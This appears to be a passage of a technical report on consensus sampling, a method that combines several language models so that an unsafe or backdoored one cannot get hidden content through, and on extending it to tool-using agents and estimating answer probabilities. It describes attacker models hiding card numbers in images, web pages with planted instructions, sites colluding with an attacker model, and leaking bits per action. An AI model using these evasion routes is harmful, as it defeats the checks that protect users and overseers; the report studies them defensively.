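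A bound of R times the risk is useful only if the risk is tiny. Kalai said in his talk that today's models may have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and ten times that is not a useful bound. He had in mind harms that an aligned model would almost never cause by accident, such as writing text that encodes a given secret. The theorem also gives no protection if all the models are unsafe, and it assumes that they report their true probabilities.

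### When the models disagree

An algorithm that always abstains is perfectly safe and completely useless. The probability that a round returns something is

Z = sum over all outputs y of the average of the s smallest probabilities of y

and the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. An attacker can lower Z by giving no probability to ordinary outputs. If most of the models are safe, however, their overlap limits the damage. The overlap of two distributions is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no output in common. With three models, two of them safe, Z is at least half the overlap of the safe pair. If they overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, and 22 rounds bring this below 10%. The same 22 rounds raise the risk bound to 22 times the safe models' risk.

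Overlap can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. In a synthetic experiment, Kalai and colleagues used two safe sources of 64-bit strings. One drew each bit as a one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.52, which gives an overlap of about 0.87. With 10,000 bits, the overlap would be about 0.046. With 40,000 bits, it would be about 0.00006, and keeping abstention below 10% against the worst attacker would take about 73,000 rounds. Overlap between real language models may shrink more slowly, because a model that reads a text with unusual punctuation tends to continue in that style. But Kalai and colleagues accept that independently trained models may hardly overlap on long texts, and they call this a central limitation.

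A different acceptance rule would not remove the conflict. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can match theirs on both abstention and the worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk. A method that never abstains has a worst-case multiple of at least 1/Z.

They also tested the algorithm on images, using Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", they invented a 20-digit credit card number. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model. The third used the same model but chose tokens so that the image encoded the number. The third source's 150 images looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from every one.

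| Method | Abstained, % (95% interval) | Returned a hidden number, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0 (0–12) | 33 (17–53) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37 (20–56) | 0 (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23 (10–42) | 0 (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10 (2–27) | 0 (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0 (0–12) | 0 (0–12) |

The 33% follows from the design, since one source in three hides a number. The abstention rates also agree with the formula. The two ordinary sources have the same distribution and the third puts all its probability on one image, so Z is one half and the expected rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, all of which lie within the intervals.

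Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, which is about right. A test on thirty prompts can't rule out a failure rate of 12%, so the theorem is much better evidence of safety. The conditions were also as favorable as possible, because the safe sources overlapped completely and the attacker didn't try to imitate them.

### From copyright to agents

The algorithm grew out of work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without a given work C. The model is *near access-free*, within b bits, on a prompt x if for every such work and every output y

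p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵇ × safe_C(y | x)

Summing over outputs gives the same inequality for any set of outputs, including the set of all outputs substantially similar to C. In one construction, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities, so a work that only one model has memorized gets a probability close to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe this construction as analogous to their algorithm with s = 1.

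One of the copyright experiments used a diffusion model, whose output probabilities are hard to compute for the same reason an agent's are. The model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The probability of an image is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths, or sequences of steps, that end in it. Vyas and colleagues used the probability of the whole path instead. They rejected a path if the full model was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to take it as either of the two models trained on half the data. A bound that holds for every path also holds for the image, because summing the path probabilities preserves the bound. The rule removed 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 images they then sampled copied the two works they had planted in the training data.

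The factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ is more reasonable than it looks, since Vyas and colleagues estimate that the safe model would produce a given image exactly with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. They add that language models avoid the difficulty because the whole text is the output. This no longer holds when a language model uses tools, because many different runs can end in the same answer.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy training data word for word. In one construction, a user sends a fixed series of prompts and recovers a few bits of the data with each. In another, a single prompt containing only the ideas of a work, which copyright does not protect, makes the model print the work itself. Both weaknesses matter for agents because an agent calls its model many times per task, and each prompt after the first contains material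 gathered along the way.

### What should count as an agent's output?

Kalai and colleagues leave agents to future work. Their theorem requires a set of possible outputs and the probability each model assigns to each output. An operator could choose the set of outputs in at least three ways.

The final answer is the natural choice of output because it is what users care about. Consensus sampling would then require each model's answer probabilities, which nobody can calculate without knowing the probabilities of the environment's responses. The operator could estimate the answer probabilities from repeated runs, as the next section describes, but the theorem assumes exact values.

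Another option is to let one agent do the research and then give its transcript to all k models, which score only the answer. The transcript becomes part of the prompt, so the calculation doesn't involve the environment. The theorem still applies because it holds for every prompt, but an attacker may have written this one.

Suppose the web contains a page with malicious instructions. A safe model working alone finds this page in one run in a million and, if it reads the page, follows the instructions with probability 0.3, so its risk is 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the attacker's model does the research, it can search for the page deliberately. Given the resulting transcript, every safe model has a risk of 0.3. With four rounds, the bound is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Vyas and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the prompt contains a copyrighted text and asks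 the model to print it. The safe model prints it too, so comparing the models doesn't reveal the problem.

The remaining choice is to use the whole trajectory. Each model would score every action in the run, including the search that found the malicious page. This doesn't require the environment factor if all the models face the same environment.

### The environment cancels from the acceptance ratio

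The following derivation is this report's own. Write τ for a trajectory, πᵢ(τ) for model i's policy factor and E(τ) for the environment factor. If every model faces the same environment, model i's trajectory probability is

pᵢ(τ) = πᵢ(τ) × E(τ)

E(τ) is the same positive number for all k models, so it doesn't affect which s of them give τ the smallest probabilities. It also multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the acceptance ratio, which leaves

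acceptance ratio = (average of the s smallest πᵢ(τ)) / (average of all k πᵢ(τ))

This is the cancellation that makes training with tools possible, applied to k models at once. The operator draws a candidate by picking a model at random and running it with real tools, which requires only sampling access to the environment. The operator then computes all k policy factors for the recorded run, which requires evaluation access to the models.

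The proof of the theorem makes no assumptions about what the outputs are, so it applies to trajectories as long as every run ends, which a limit on turns can ensure. Now let U be the set of all trajectories that end in an unsafe answer. Model i's probability of U is its answer probability for the unsafe answers, so

P(the returned answer is unsafe) ≤ R × (average of the s smallest answer probabilities of "unsafe")

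The bound is stated in terms of answer probabilities, but the operator never has to compute them or know anything about the search engine.

For example, suppose k = 3, s = 2, and the models' policy factors for a run are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02. The average of the two smallest is 0.06 and the average of all three is about 0.107, so the acceptance ratio is 0.5625. If the environment factor is 0.7, the trajectory probabilities are 0.14, 0.07 and 0.014, and the ratio is still 0.5625. An environment factor of one in a billion would give the same ratio.

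The result changes when the models face different environments. If the first model's environment gives these responses only a tenth as often, its trajectory probability is proportional to 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the correct acceptance ratio is 0.02/0.0467, or about 0.43. An operator who used only the policy factors would still accept with probability 0.5625 and so return this run 1.3 times as often as the theorem allows.

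The error has no upper limit. A website could recognize the first model by its network address and show a malicious page only to that model. Any of the three models would follow the page's instructions after reading it, so their policy factors for the run are similar and the operator accepts the run. But the two safe models would never have seen the page, so the correct acceptance ratio is zero.

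The theorem holds even when a website colludes with an attacker's model, provided the site's responses depend only on the text it receives. Suppose the site serves a malicious page to anyone whose query contains a secret password. A safe model that typed the password would get the same page, so the environment is the same for every model. Safe models are very unlikely to type the password, so their policy factors are tiny and the operator rejects the run.

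The theorem also gives no estimate of the safe models' own risk. For an agent, this risk depends on the environment as well as the model. A model that is safe with a clean document collection may be unsafe on the open web, and the bound rises with the model's risk.

### What trajectory scoring costs

Two models can give the same answers after doing quite different things. Suppose one always searches the web before it answers and the other never does, and both answer "yes" with probability 0.9. Their answers overlap completely and their trajectories not at all. More generally, if S is the set of safe models, then for any answer y

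sum over runs τ ending in y of min pᵢ(τ) ≤ min over S of the sum of pᵢ(τ) over the same runs

where the minimum on the left is also over S. The right-hand side is the smallest answer probability of y. Overlap on trajectories is therefore never larger than overlap on answers. The same argument applies to Z, so scoring trajectories never lowers the abstention rate and usually raises it.

Small differences in wording are enough to cause this. Suppose two models' answers are always distributed identically, but each search query has two equivalent phrasings, and one model uses the first phrasing 90% of the time while the other uses it 10% of the time. The overlap between their trajectories is 0.2 after one search and 0.017 after five, if the choices are independent. An agent that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has far more opportunities to differ.

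Kalai and colleagues suggest training or combining models so that they all stay close to a common "canonical" distribution. In one version, large models write short hints for a small model that is unlikely to hide anything. A strict format for agents' tool calls might similarly help by leaving fewer ways to make the same request. Nobody has yet shown how much overlap this would give on realistic tasks.

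A more serious problem is that the algorithm rejects a run only after it has happened. Rejected text harms nobody because nobody reads it, but an agent whose run is rejected may already have sent an email or deleted a file. If one of three models is an attacker, its agent acts in the first round with probability one third. The theorem limits the chance that the algorithm returns that agent's run to the user, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with its tools. The agent may even leak a secret in a search query. The operator therefore has to either use harmless tools or undo rejected runs. A later section discusses undoing runs in code sandboxes.

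Alternatively, the operator could apply consensus sampling to every action before carrying it out. Rejected tool calls would then never reach the environment, but the guarantee would be weaker. If every safe model takes a harmful action with probability at most ε, whatever the history, then a run of T actions has a risk of at most T × R × ε. But some harms consist of several steps that each look harmless. The bound on their risk is multiplied by R at every step, so with ten actions and R = 4 it grows by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. An attacker can also smuggle out up to 2.3 bits of information per action, much as in Cohen's series of prompts, whereas scoring a whole trajectory allows 2.3 bits for the entire returned run.

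A trajectory includes the model's reasoning, so every other model has to score that too. Outsiders can't do this when a company hides its models' reasoning. Even with full access, a model may assign a very low probability to another model's reasoning, which lowers the overlap further. The operator could instead define the output as the visible part of the run and sum over all the reasoning each model might have done. The environment factor would still cancel, because the tools respond only to visible actions, but the sum has far too many terms to compute. As the first section showed, the probability of the visible text given one piece of reasoning can't replace this sum.

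Finally, one candidate can change the environment for the next. If the first agent books the last seat on a flight, the second finds the flight full. The acceptance ratio remains correct within each round as long as every model would have faced the same conditions in that round. But the bound is now the sum of the safe models' average risks in R possibly different environments, instead of R times their risk in the original one. An attacker's agent could leave malicious instructions in a shared file. If the algorithm rejects that run, a safe agent may read the file in the next round. The safe models' risk in that round may then be large, which would make the bound weak.

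### Removing abstention

Agents would make abstention more common, but Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that avoids it, called Reliable Consensus Sampling, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, first released in December 2025. The first R rounds are the same as in consensus sampling. If the algorithm rejects every candidate, it enters a "trace phase", where it keeps up to s candidates with the highest acceptance ratios. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give that candidate. It then returns the candidate with the largest total.

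The reason for ignoring the smallest probabilities is that an attacker can make a good response look suspicious by giving it almost no probability. Cui and colleagues derive the bound

P(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ(U)

where ρ(U) is the probability that the trace phase returns something unsafe. They treat the second term as negligible for large R. That requires R to be large compared with 1/Z, which is hard to achieve if the models rarely overlap.

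They tested both methods in simulations, using safe distributions based on the outputs of three Qwen models and unsafe distributions made by altering these. The "safe rate" is the share of all cases, including abstentions, in which the returned response came from a safe model. In the remaining cases, the response came from an unsafe model, and their share is calculated here from the published averages.

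| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe / abstained / unsafe, % | Reliable Consensus Sampling: safe / abstained / unsafe, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4 / 71.8 / 7.8 | 82.9 / 0 / 17.1 |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8 / 72.5 / 11.7 | 81.5 / 0 / 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 / 83.0 / 15.6 | 67.9 / 0 / 32.1 |

Cui and colleagues report a roughly fivefold increase in the safe rate. In every setting, a larger share of the responses that users receive is safe with the new method. But the method also returns responses from unsafe models more often, about twice as often in the first and third settings. That may be a bad trade when the risk is a hidden message or a planted security flaw, because when the method abstains, the user only goes without an answer.

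The card-number experiment shows how the trace phase can go wrong. With R = 2, the algorithm rejects both candidates with probability 0.25, and when it does, there is an 8/9 chance that at least one of them hides the number. The trace phase keeps both candidates and selects one that hides the number, because the attacker's model gives that image a probability of 1. The method would therefore return a hidden number in about 22% of cases, while consensus sampling would practically never do so. Continuing the ordinary rounds until one succeeds would also avoid abstention. In this example, that would take two rounds on average, and the risk would be at most twice that of the safe models.

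Like the original, Reliable Consensus Sampling requires drawing outputs from every model and getting every model's probability for them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and they sketch a variant in which each model instead scores its support for every candidate output. The proof doesn't carry over to these scores, because it requires the reported numbers to be the probabilities with which the models produce the candidate.

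For agents, the trace phase would need more access than computing the acceptance ratio does. The acceptance ratio compares several models' probabilities for one run, so the environment factor cancels. The trace phase compares totals for different runs, which have different environment factors, so these don't cancel. Suppose the totals of the policy factors are 0.3 for one run and 0.2 for another, and the environment factors are 0.1 and 0.5. The correct totals are 0.03 and 0.10, so the second run should be returned, but an operator who knew only the policy factors would return the first.

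## Estimating the probability of an answer by repeated runs

Training and consensus sampling don't need the environment's probabilities because they compare models on the same run. An evaluator who wants to calculate how often an agent answers "yes" does need them, because the probability of "yes" is a sum of trajectory probabilities, each of which includes an environment factor. The evaluator can't look up these factors, but can estimate the sum by running the agent many times and taking the fraction of runs that end in "yes".

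### The answer probability as an average

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treat a chain of model calls as a probabilistic program, which is a program in which some variables take random values. In a "cascade", these values are pieces of text drawn from a language model. To answer a question Q, for example, the program draws a thought T and then an answer A, so

P(A | Q) = sum over all T of P(A | Q, T) × P(T | Q)

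Dohan and colleagues suggest writing the call to the calculator or web browser directly into the program. Everything before the answer, including the search results, then takes the place of T.

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the probability of an answer has to be approximated. One shortcut keeps only the most probable thought. In the search example, the most probable history is a search that returns page A, so this shortcut would put the probability of "yes" at 0.9 instead of 0.652. Another shortcut, called self-consistency, samples several thoughts with their answers and picks the most common answer. The share of runs that end in a given answer is also an estimate of that answer's probability.

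The model's own probabilities give a better estimate. Write h for everything in a run before the answer, and π(y | h) for the model's probability of answer y after h. Then

P(y) = sum over all h of P(h) × π(y | h) = average of π(y | h) over runs

P(h) includes the environment's probabilities, but the evaluator doesn't have to compute it, because running the agent with its real tools produces each history h with probability P(h). The evaluator runs the agent until it is about to answer, records the model's probability of "yes" at that point, and averages these probabilities over many runs. This requires access to the model's probabilities, but the evaluator only needs to sample the environment's responses.

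In the search example, a run gives the figure 0.9 with probability 0.56 (page A), 0.2 with probability 0.24 (page B) and 0.5 with probability 0.2 (no search). The weighted average of these figures is 0.652, which matches the answer probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the answer probability for any number of runs.

A customer can estimate the probability of an answer even when the reasoning is hidden, as long as the provider reports the probability of the final answer on each run. In the first section's example, the customer saw 0.96 on three quarters of the runs that read page A and 0.72 on the rest. The average over these runs is 0.9, which is the probability the customer wants.

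But the runs must be a fair sample. Dohan and colleagues had a language model play Twenty Questions against itself, with 50 conversations per secret word, and it solved 29% of the tasks. They dropped some conversations, for instance when the guesser produced something that wasn't a question, so the sample doesn't represent everything the model does. In the search example, dropping the runs without a search would raise the average from 0.652 to 0.69. Scoring "yes" only on the runs that produced it raises the average further, to 0.787, because those are mostly runs in which "yes" was likely.

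### Averaging or counting

Counting "yes" answers also gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisier one. The variance of a single counted run is 0.652 × 0.348 = 0.227, and it has two parts:

0.227 = 0.088 + 0.139

Differences between histories, such as which page the search engine returned, account for 0.088 of the variance, and the model's random choice of answer after each history accounts for the other 0.139. Averaging the model's probabilities removes the variance from that random choice, so its standard error is never larger than that of counting answers. After 100 runs, the standard error is 0.030 with averaging and 0.048 with counting. Counting would need 258 runs to reach 0.030.

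This advantage mostly disappears if the reasoning has already determined the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured how much the probability of a model's final answer depends on its reasoning. They trained small models on school maths problems and collected 128 pairs of reasoning and answer from each. They replaced each piece of reasoning with five others of similar length, written for different problems, and recomputed the probability of the original answer. The probability fell by an average of 0.90 for one Qwen model but only 0.05 for one Gemma model. The falls varied from case to case, with standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

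A fall of 0.90 is possible only if the Qwen model gave its answers an average probability of at least 0.90 after its own reasoning. In the prompt's worked examples, the reasoning states the total and the answer line repeats it, so the answer is mostly settled before the answer line. If nearly every run gives an answer a probability close to 0 or 1, averaging those probabilities is almost the same as counting the runs that end in that answer.

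Sullivan and Koller used this test to check that the models rely on their written reasoning. I think it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the substituted reasoning usually states a different number, and a model that just copied the last number it saw would fail the same way.

They also cut the reasoning short after each tenth of its length. For nearly all the models, the probability of the final answer rose as more of the reasoning was included. An evaluator therefore can't save money by scoring the answer halfway through a run, because that would measure how likely the model is to give the answer if it has to stop thinking immediately.

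### Averaging the logarithms

Software usually reports the logarithms of probabilities, because the probabilities of long texts are too small to store. It is tempting to average these logarithms directly, but this gives the wrong number. In the search example, the average is

0.56 × ln 0.9 + 0.24 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 = −0.58

while the logarithm of the true answer probability is ln 0.652 = −0.43. Converting −0.58 back gives 0.56 instead of 0.652, and more runs don't reduce the error. The logarithm punishes small values heavily, so the runs that read page B pull the average down too far. If the model gave "yes" a probability of zero after even one possible history, the average would be minus infinity.

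The evaluator should convert each logarithm back to a probability, average the probabilities, and then take the logarithm of that average. The result is slightly too low on average, but the bias is about 0.001 with 100 runs and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs. The average of the logarithms can still serve as a lower bound, because its expected value never exceeds the true logarithm.

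### Long answers and rare answers

Dohan and colleagues note that counting identical answers is practical because most standard benchmarks have answers of only a couple of words. If the answer is a 200-token paragraph, two runs may never produce the same one. Averaging the paragraph's probability given each run's history still produces an estimate, but usually a bad one. Suppose the log probability of each token in the answer varies independently between histories, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a 20-token answer, about 120 runs bring the standard error down to 10% of the true probability. For a 200-token answer, this takes about 300,000 runs, because the average depends on a few rare histories that make the paragraph much more likely than usual. A typical single run gives about one fifty-fifth of the true value.

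An evaluator usually wants to know how often the agent makes a particular recommendation, such as surgery, in any wording, rather than the probability of an exact paragraph. This could be calculated by summing the probabilities of every wording that recommends surgery, but it is more realistic to run the agent repeatedly, have someone classify the answers, and count them.

Rare answers are hard to estimate even if they are short. The safe model in the previous section had a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷, because it found the malicious page in only one run in a million. If an evaluator runs it 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that it never finds that page. From 10,000 runs without an incident, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.0003, which is a thousand times the true figure.

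If the rarity comes from the model's own choices, the evaluator can use importance sampling, which means making the rare choice more often and correcting for it afterwards. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) builds this into LLaMPPL, a programming library for language models. A program can draw a value from a substitute distribution, and the library multiplies the run's weight by the value's true probability divided by its substitute probability.

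Suppose the only way to reach the malicious page is a query that the model writes once in a million runs. The evaluator forces this query in half of the runs and gives those runs a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5. About 100 runs then estimate the risk to within 10%. Without forcing, the same precision would take about 100 million runs. Forcing doesn't work if the model often writes the query but the search engine rarely returns the page. The evaluator can't make the engine return the page, and even if they could, they would need to know the engine's probability of returning it to calculate the correct weight, and they don't. A later section describes another approach, which restarts runs from promising intermediate points.

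### Estimates in rules that need exact numbers

A standard error of 0.030 is fine for a progress report, but it can lead to wrong decisions if a rule treats the estimate as exact. Suppose an operator approves an agent only if its estimated probability of "yes" is above 0.7. The agent in the example has a probability of 0.652, so it should fail, but it passes about 5% of the time with 100 averaged runs and about 13% of the time with 100 counted runs.

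Ranking agents by estimated probability tends to put those whose estimates are too high by chance at the top. If ten agents all have a true probability of 0.652 and the operator picks the one with the highest estimate from 100 runs, that estimate will be about 0.70 on average.

Noise also weakens the guarantee of consensus sampling. The acceptance ratio divides by an average of probabilities, and underestimating this denominator raises the ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In an example with two models, at least one of which is assumed to be safe, one model has no tools and answers "yes" with probability exactly 0.2, and the other is the search agent. The correct acceptance ratio for "yes" is 0.47. If the operator estimates the search agent's probability from a single fresh run each time, the ratio averages 0.56, so the algorithm returns "yes" 1.19 times as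 often as the theorem allows. With 100 runs, the excess is below 0.001.

The guarantee is meant for outputs that safe models almost never produce, and for those an estimate from repeated runs may be wrong by a factor of thousands. An operator could add a safety margin and accept a small chance that the error exceeds it, but that chance would have to be as small as the risks in question. Keeping an estimate within 0.01 of the truth, with at most a one-in-ten-million chance of failure, takes about 84,000 runs by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Even then, an estimate with that margin can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻³.

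### The same problem in science

Physicists and biologists met this problem long before language models. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, review how scientists draw conclusions from simulators, which are programs that take some parameters, make a series of random choices and output data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data for given parameters. It is a sum or integral over every path the program could take to those data:

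p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

Here θ stands for the parameters (for an agent, the model with its settings), z for the hidden random choices (everything before the answer), and x for the data (the answer). The likelihood has a definite value, but nobody can calculate it for a realistic simulator. The field used to be called "likelihood-free inference", which Cranmer and colleagues consider a bit of a misnomer, since researchers usually try to estimate the likelihood.

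The traditional methods resemble counting. In approximate Bayesian computation, scientists run the simulator with many different parameters and keep the parameters whose output is close to the real data. In another method, they run the simulator repeatedly and make a histogram of its outputs, as physicists did in discovering the Higgs boson. In the worst case, both methods need a number of runs that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so scientists first reduce the data to a few summary numbers. Recording only whether an agent said "yes" is a similar summary, and it loses the rest of the answer.

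Cranmer and colleagues recommend using any additional quantities that can be extracted from the simulator. One is the probability of the output given the hidden choices. For an agent, this is π(y | h), which the averaging method uses. Another is the ratio of a complete run's probabilities under two sets of parameters, which is the policy ratio used in training.

The review also describes a way to estimate the ratio of two likelihoods without estimating either of them. Scientists train a classifier to tell which of two settings produced an output. If the classifier is shown equal numbers of outputs from both settings and assigns probability c to the first setting for a given output, the estimated ratio of the first likelihood to the second is c/(1 − c). In the first section, the search agent says "yes" with probability 0.652 and the second model does so with probability 0.748. Given a "yes",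 an ideal classifier would assign the search agent a probability of 0.652/1.4, or about 0.466, which implies a ratio of 0.87. This method requires only the ability to sample outputs, including from the models.

### From the ratio of runs to the ratio of answers

The policy ratio compares how likely two models are to produce a whole run, but somebody may instead want to compare how likely they are to give the same answer. *TeamFlowRL* (Zou, Zhang et al., 2026) relates the two ratios for a different kind of agent, one that controls simulated robots and game characters. These agents choose each action by refining random noise in ten steps. Many sequences of steps lead to the same action, so the probability of an action is as hard to compute as the probability of an answer. The paper proves that the ratio for the whole sequence, averaged over sequences from the old policy that end in a given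 action, equals the ratio for that action.

In the search example, the policy ratio of the second model to the first is 3 for "yes" runs that read page B and 1 for the other "yes" runs. Weighted by this ratio, the first model's "yes" runs add up to 0.748, as in the section on training, so the average ratio among them is

0.748 / 0.652 = 1.15

which is the ratio of the two answer probabilities. No individual run has this ratio. The variance of the ratio over all runs is 0.24 for whole runs and 0.041 for answers alone, and Zou, Zhang and colleagues prove that it can never be smaller for whole runs.

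Training with the ratios of whole sequences improved their agents in all 51 combinations of task and dataset, by 47.3% on average. The noise was evidently tolerable with ten steps, but a language agent may write thousands of tokens. Some runs in the earlier section on training were 10⁹⁹ times as likely after training as before, and such a ratio is almost useless for estimating how much more likely the answer became.

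Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, needs another probability, that of a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what the agent observes in between. The policy factor is not this probability, because it is conditional on the observations. He proposes to simulate the environment many times, force the agent to take the chosen actions, multiply the probabilities the agent would have given those actions, and average the products over the runs. For "search, then yes", the product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the engine returns page A and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it returns page B. Weighted by the engine's odds of returning each page, the average is 0.552.

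The estimate can fail badly, as in one of Belikov's own examples. A dealer shows a robot a series of random cards, and the robot moves its hand left for red and right for black. Given the cards, every move is certain, so the policy factor of any run is 1. But a particular sequence of 20 moves has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A simulated run contributes 1 if all 20 cards match the moves and 0 otherwise, so a thousand simulations will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. Belikov subtracts the logarithm of the estimate in a reward, so an estimate of zero would make the reward infinite.

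### Intercepting the random draws

All of these estimates treat the environment as a black box. If the environment is a program that somebody can modify, its probabilities may be recoverable. In *Etalumis*, Baydin, Shao and colleagues (2019) recovered them for Sherpa, a particle physics simulator with nearly a million lines of code. In their setup, Sherpa requests each random number from an outside program instead of drawing it itself. The outside program chooses the number and records it, along with its probability distribution and the place in the code where the request was made. The researchers encountered about 25,000 such random variables across their experiments.

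The record can be used to compute the probability of a complete run, which for an agent would include the environment factor. Computing the probability of the output still requires a sum over all the paths that lead to it. The outside program can also steer the simulator towards rare outcomes and correct for this with weights, because it has both the true and the substitute probabilities. If a search engine worked this way, an evaluator could force the malicious page to appear.

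Steering a simulator well takes a lot of computation. Baydin and colleagues used two methods. One makes small changes to a run's random choices and runs the simulator again, up to millions of times for a single observation. The other trains a neural network to propose good choices. They recorded 15 million runs to train it, but the training has to be done only once per simulator.

The level of interception also matters. According to *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2018), an earlier paper on the same system, Sherpa draws only uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and then transforms them. Suppose the search engine did the same and returned page A whenever the number was below 0.7. One couldn't tell from a record of the number 0.42 that page A had a probability of 0.7, because every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One would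 also have to know which numbers lead to page A. The researchers handled one important choice in Sherpa separately, treating how a particle decays as a draw from a list of options with known probabilities.

Rerouting the draws was easy in Sherpa because it already let users plug in their own random number generator. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) describes the same technique for epidemic simulators, where the researchers replaced the generator in existing code. A company that runs a live search engine is unlikely to let its users do this. Even if it did, the results would also depend on things a random number generator doesn't control, such as which pages had changed since the last visit.

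## Live web search: responses with no fixed distribution

Agents that research questions online depend on live search engines, whose results change as the web changes. A common test for such agents is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's makers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions.

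The benchmark supplies questions and answers, but not the web pages that support the answers, so it doesn't specify an environment. Evaluators usually let the agent search the live web. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) object that such evaluations compare whole systems at one moment and don't show how much of a score is due to the search service.

### Why identical queries get different responses

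A search engine may add pages to its index or change how it ranks existing ones between two identical queries. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research images, notes that results also vary with the user's location and the search provider, and that the service it used doesn't reveal the version of its ranking model. Personalised results also depend on the user's account and past searches.

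The owner of a page may edit it, move it or take it down. *UniACE* (2026) reports that some BrowseComp questions had become impossible to solve or verify because the original pages had expired or were no longer accessible. It is hard to say how many. Chen and colleagues verified the evidence for 830 questions but lost the other 436 for several reasons, including that the model gathering the evidence sometimes declined to answer or cited web addresses that didn't exist.

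Sometimes the response is an error. The search service may refuse queries beyond a certain number, called a rate limit, or a website may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated visitors. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that such barriers will become more restrictive. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that the evaluator's own software also affects what the agent sees, through its rules for timeouts and retries.

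### Measured drift

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a language model to judge whether another model's answers are correct, and let the judge search the web when it is unsure. To measure how much search results change, they sent a search engine 2,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and sent the same questions again about three months later. They compared the top three results using the Jaccard overlap, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of different pages in the two lists together. Two lists of three pages have an overlap of 0.5 if they share two pages and 0.2 if they share one. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, and fell to 0.30 and 0.24 when a page had to keep its rank to count as shared.

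The judge performed about as well with the new pages. Badshah and colleagues had used the old results to set confidence thresholds that should keep its error rate below 20%. The error rate went from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA. They conclude that drift changed which pages came back more than it changed the quality of the evidence. However, an average over thousands of questions can stay the same while the verdicts on many individual questions flip. Trivia answers also tend to appear on many pages, whereas a BrowseComp question may depend on one obscure page.

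Results can drift even when no new material could match the query. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) describes repeated searches for videos from a fixed period in the past. After three months, overlap with the first results was as low as about 0.3. The later searches also returned old videos that the earlier ones had missed, so deleted videos don't explain the drift.

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an agent's finished work goes out of date. Their agents carried out 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products, and a judge model checked the agents' claims against the live pages they cited. One fixed set of outputs scored 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. When the judge scored another fixed set five times, the totals differed by less than one point, so noise in the judging doesn't explain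 the drop. Some of the drop may come from pages that failed to load.

Huang and colleagues also did new runs of three agents, 30 days apart. Performance did not systematically decline, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. The probability of a satisfactory answer can therefore be fairly stable even when the probability of a particular answer changes. For example, if a bag sells out, an agent may recommend a different one the next month and do the task equally well.

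Answers also vary over periods too short for much drift. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that one system, GPT-Search, changed its answers to 15% to 22% of questions when asked them again after five minutes and after 24 hours. The questions allowed only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer. *Ask Again* (2026) compared lists of recommendations from ChatGPT, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical lists. Pairs of answers based on the same search query averaged 0.819 if they cited the same websites and 0.774 if they didn't. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when the cited websites matched, though the model may have read different pages on those sites.

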